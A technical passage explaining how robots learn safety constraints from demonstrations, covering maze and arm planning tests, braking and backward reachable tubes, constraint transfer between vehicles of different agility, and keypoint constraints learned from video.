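The arm's joints moved a total of 8.19 radians. They moved 18.24 radians with a similar planner that had no demonstrations and did not assume box-shaped obstacles, and 143.31 with one that assumed every route was free until the arm hit something. Neither alternative had the demonstrations, so the comparison shows how much the learner's prior knowledge helped but gives little evidence of how much caution added to the movement. When people gave the demonstrations in virtual reality, the learner's total was 7.78 radians.

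The arm's sensors could detect a collision but not exactly where on the arm it happened. Chou and colleagues represented this uncertainty with 300 possible contact points, and updating the belief took 30 minutes. In the maze test below, the drone's laser scanner showed directly whether each point was safe, so an update with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds.

### The maze

The third test best measures how much performance a planner loses by staying inside the guaranteed-safe set. A simulated quadrotor had to cross a maze with some known obstacles and five unknown ones, described by 30 numbers. Five demonstrations showed roughly where the unknown obstacles were but little about their size. The quadrotor could see 2 metres ahead, and the cost function was the sum of its squared control inputs.

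| Planner | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Weighs the consistent constraints | 1.28 |
| Assumes unseen space is free | 5.51 |
| Stays in the guaranteed-safe set | 6.29 |

The guaranteed-safe planner took a long detour to avoid every place an obstacle might be. The optimistic planner explored a passage that the demonstrations suggested was blocked, and had to turn back. The planner that weighed the constraints avoided that passage. It also cut through one ambiguous region that was probably clear, with backup plans in case it wasn't. Chou and colleagues estimate that planning took about a minute.

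None of these planners was given the true obstacles, so the test doesn't compare 1.28 with the lowest possible cost. CoCoRL's grid experiments did include such a comparison.

In the maze, unlike in the other two tests, the planner had to avoid collisions entirely. It could send the drone into an ambiguous region only if the drone would detect any obstacle there in time to brake.

### Safe states with no way out

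Braking matters for the same reason it did for the cart that was within its limits but moving too fast to stay there. A car that can brake at most at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is 15 metres from a wall at that speed, it hasn't touched the wall yet, but it will hit it at about 13 metres per second even under full braking.

A planner that only checks whether each state is in the guaranteed-safe set can allow a car to reach a state from which it can't stop in time. For example, suppose one demonstration passes 10 metres from a wall at 2 metres per second, and another passes 100 metres away at 30 metres per second. If the learner assumes that the safe set is a box in distance and speed, it certifies 10 metres at 30 metres per second as safe. This is correct if the rule is only "don't touch the wall", but the car would need 56 metres to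 stop.

The planner therefore needs a set that is also control invariant, as the hull of recorded runs was for the linear cart. Other guaranteed-safe sets may not be. In the maze, Chou and colleagues added two conditions for every ambiguous position on the plan:

- The drone must have a clear view of the position from an earlier point at most 2 metres away.
- Two time steps before reaching it, the drone must be able to brake to a stop without violating any consistent constraint.

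These conditions limit the drone's speed. If it could brake at 4 metres per second squared and react instantly, it could approach a place visible only from 2 metres away at no more than 4 metres per second. The conditions also assume a simplified drone whose controls directly set its acceleration.

### What the demonstrations reveal about stopping

A learner may infer some of this from the demonstrations. Safe control researchers call the states where failure has already happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube also includes every state from which the system can no longer avoid failure. For the car, the failure set contains the states where it has hit the wall, and the tube also includes the state where it is 15 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second.

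In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations can't distinguish between the two:

1. An expert who avoids the failure set also avoids the tube, because entering the tube would lead to failure.
2. An expert who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it.
3. The same policies are therefore optimal under either constraint.

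They then consider a learner that trains a classifier to separate the expert's states from those of an unconstrained policy. Both policies are partly random, so the unconstrained policy eventually visits every state, and the expert eventually visits every state outside the tube. The classifier therefore learns to label a state unsafe with certainty exactly when the state is in the tube.

This result holds only if the classifier is perfect and the expert visits every state outside the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage is hard to guarantee, though demonstrations of many tasks help. The proof also assumes that every state in the tube leads to failure. But from some of these states, only the worst possible disturbance would cause failure, so an expert might pass through them safely in milder conditions.

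The first result means that a set-valued learner's version space contains both the failure set and the tube, if the hypothesis class can express them. States in the tube but outside the failure set are ambiguous, so a planner restricted to the guaranteed-safe set avoids them. The box in distance and speed couldn't express the tube, so its guaranteed-safe set included a state from which the car couldn't stop.

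Qadri and colleagues tested their claim on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. Both cars moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5, so it could reverse at 0.9 and escape the strongest push. Its tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The other car could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at just 0.1, and its tube was much larger.

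Qadri and colleagues trained policies to act as experts on about 200 tasks per car, then used Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to learn a constraint from each set of demonstrations. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver had calculated. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited. They averaged the classification scores over three runs.

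### Using the constraint on another vehicle

If the learner recovers a tube, the constraint it learns depends on who gave the demonstrations. For example, a sports car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared must stay at least 25 metres from a wall when driving towards it at 20 metres per second, while a lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared must stay at least 50 metres away at the same speed.

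If the demonstrations come from the lorry, a planner for the sports car will keep 50 metres away, twice as far as necessary. Qadri and colleagues make the general point that a constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious. Sometimes the more agile system may have no permitted route.

If the demonstrations come from the sports car, the constraint allows the lorry to be 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. A planner that checks each state separately would accept this, and the lorry would crash. A planner that simulates the lorry's own braking would keep the lorry 50 metres away.

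Qadri and colleagues also claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't follow if the less agile system's tube contains the other tube, as they assume. A lorry, for example, must stay outside its own tube to remain safe, so it already avoids the smaller tube learned from a sports car, and the added constraint rules out no safe states. The constraint excludes safe states only when it is transferred to a more agile system.

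A tube can still be useful when the dynamics stay the same. It rules out many hopeless policies at once, so Qadri and colleagues expect a learner that knows the tube to need fewer trials to find a good policy.

### Video demonstrations and real robots

All the planning tests in Chou and colleagues' two 2020 papers ran in simulation. People gave the demonstrations for the bartender test and one version of the shelf test. Chou's 2022 dissertation added physical experiments, in which a robot carried out plans based on a learned temporal-logic formula.

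In most of the more recent tests, the planner uses one fitted constraint instead of a guaranteed-safe set. In the 2025 study of several interacting agents, all 100 simulated plans based on the learned constraint were safe, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a simulated quadcopter and swimmer reaching their goals with a learned collision constraint.

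*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning constraints from video with depth measurements and a record of the controls. In one example, a person turns a hammer and inserts it into a holder. The method selects a few points on each object and tracks them in three dimensions, and a neural network learns how the controls move the points. The method then uses relaxed KKT conditions to infer limits on orientation and minimum distances between points and objects. Each stage of the task can have its own constraints.

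Tracking errors make these limits inexact. Suppose a point on the hammer appears to come within 30 centimetres of an object's centre, and each of the two positions may be wrong by 1 centimetre. If the demonstrator came as close as the constraint allows, the true minimum distance is between 28 and 32 centimetres, so a planner that keeps 32 centimetres away allows for the error. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, with an extra term for errors in the learned dynamics. The bound assumes that the errors don't change which constraints the demonstration touches. When planning, Qiu and colleagues also add a margin for the errors that build up as the network predicts further ahead.

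Such margins protect against errors in one constraint, but not against the other constraints that fit the same video. The learner drops any candidate constraint that didn't affect the demonstrations. If the demonstrator never brought the hammer within 40 centimetres of a lamp, and the lamp didn't affect the route, the planner may later move the hammer past the lamp at a distance of 5 centimetres. A planner that kept every consistent constraint would keep the hammer at least 40 centimetres away.

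Qiu and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on real robots, using navigation tasks and tasks that involved handling rigid and soft objects. They report that it was safer and more successful than the methods they compared it with.
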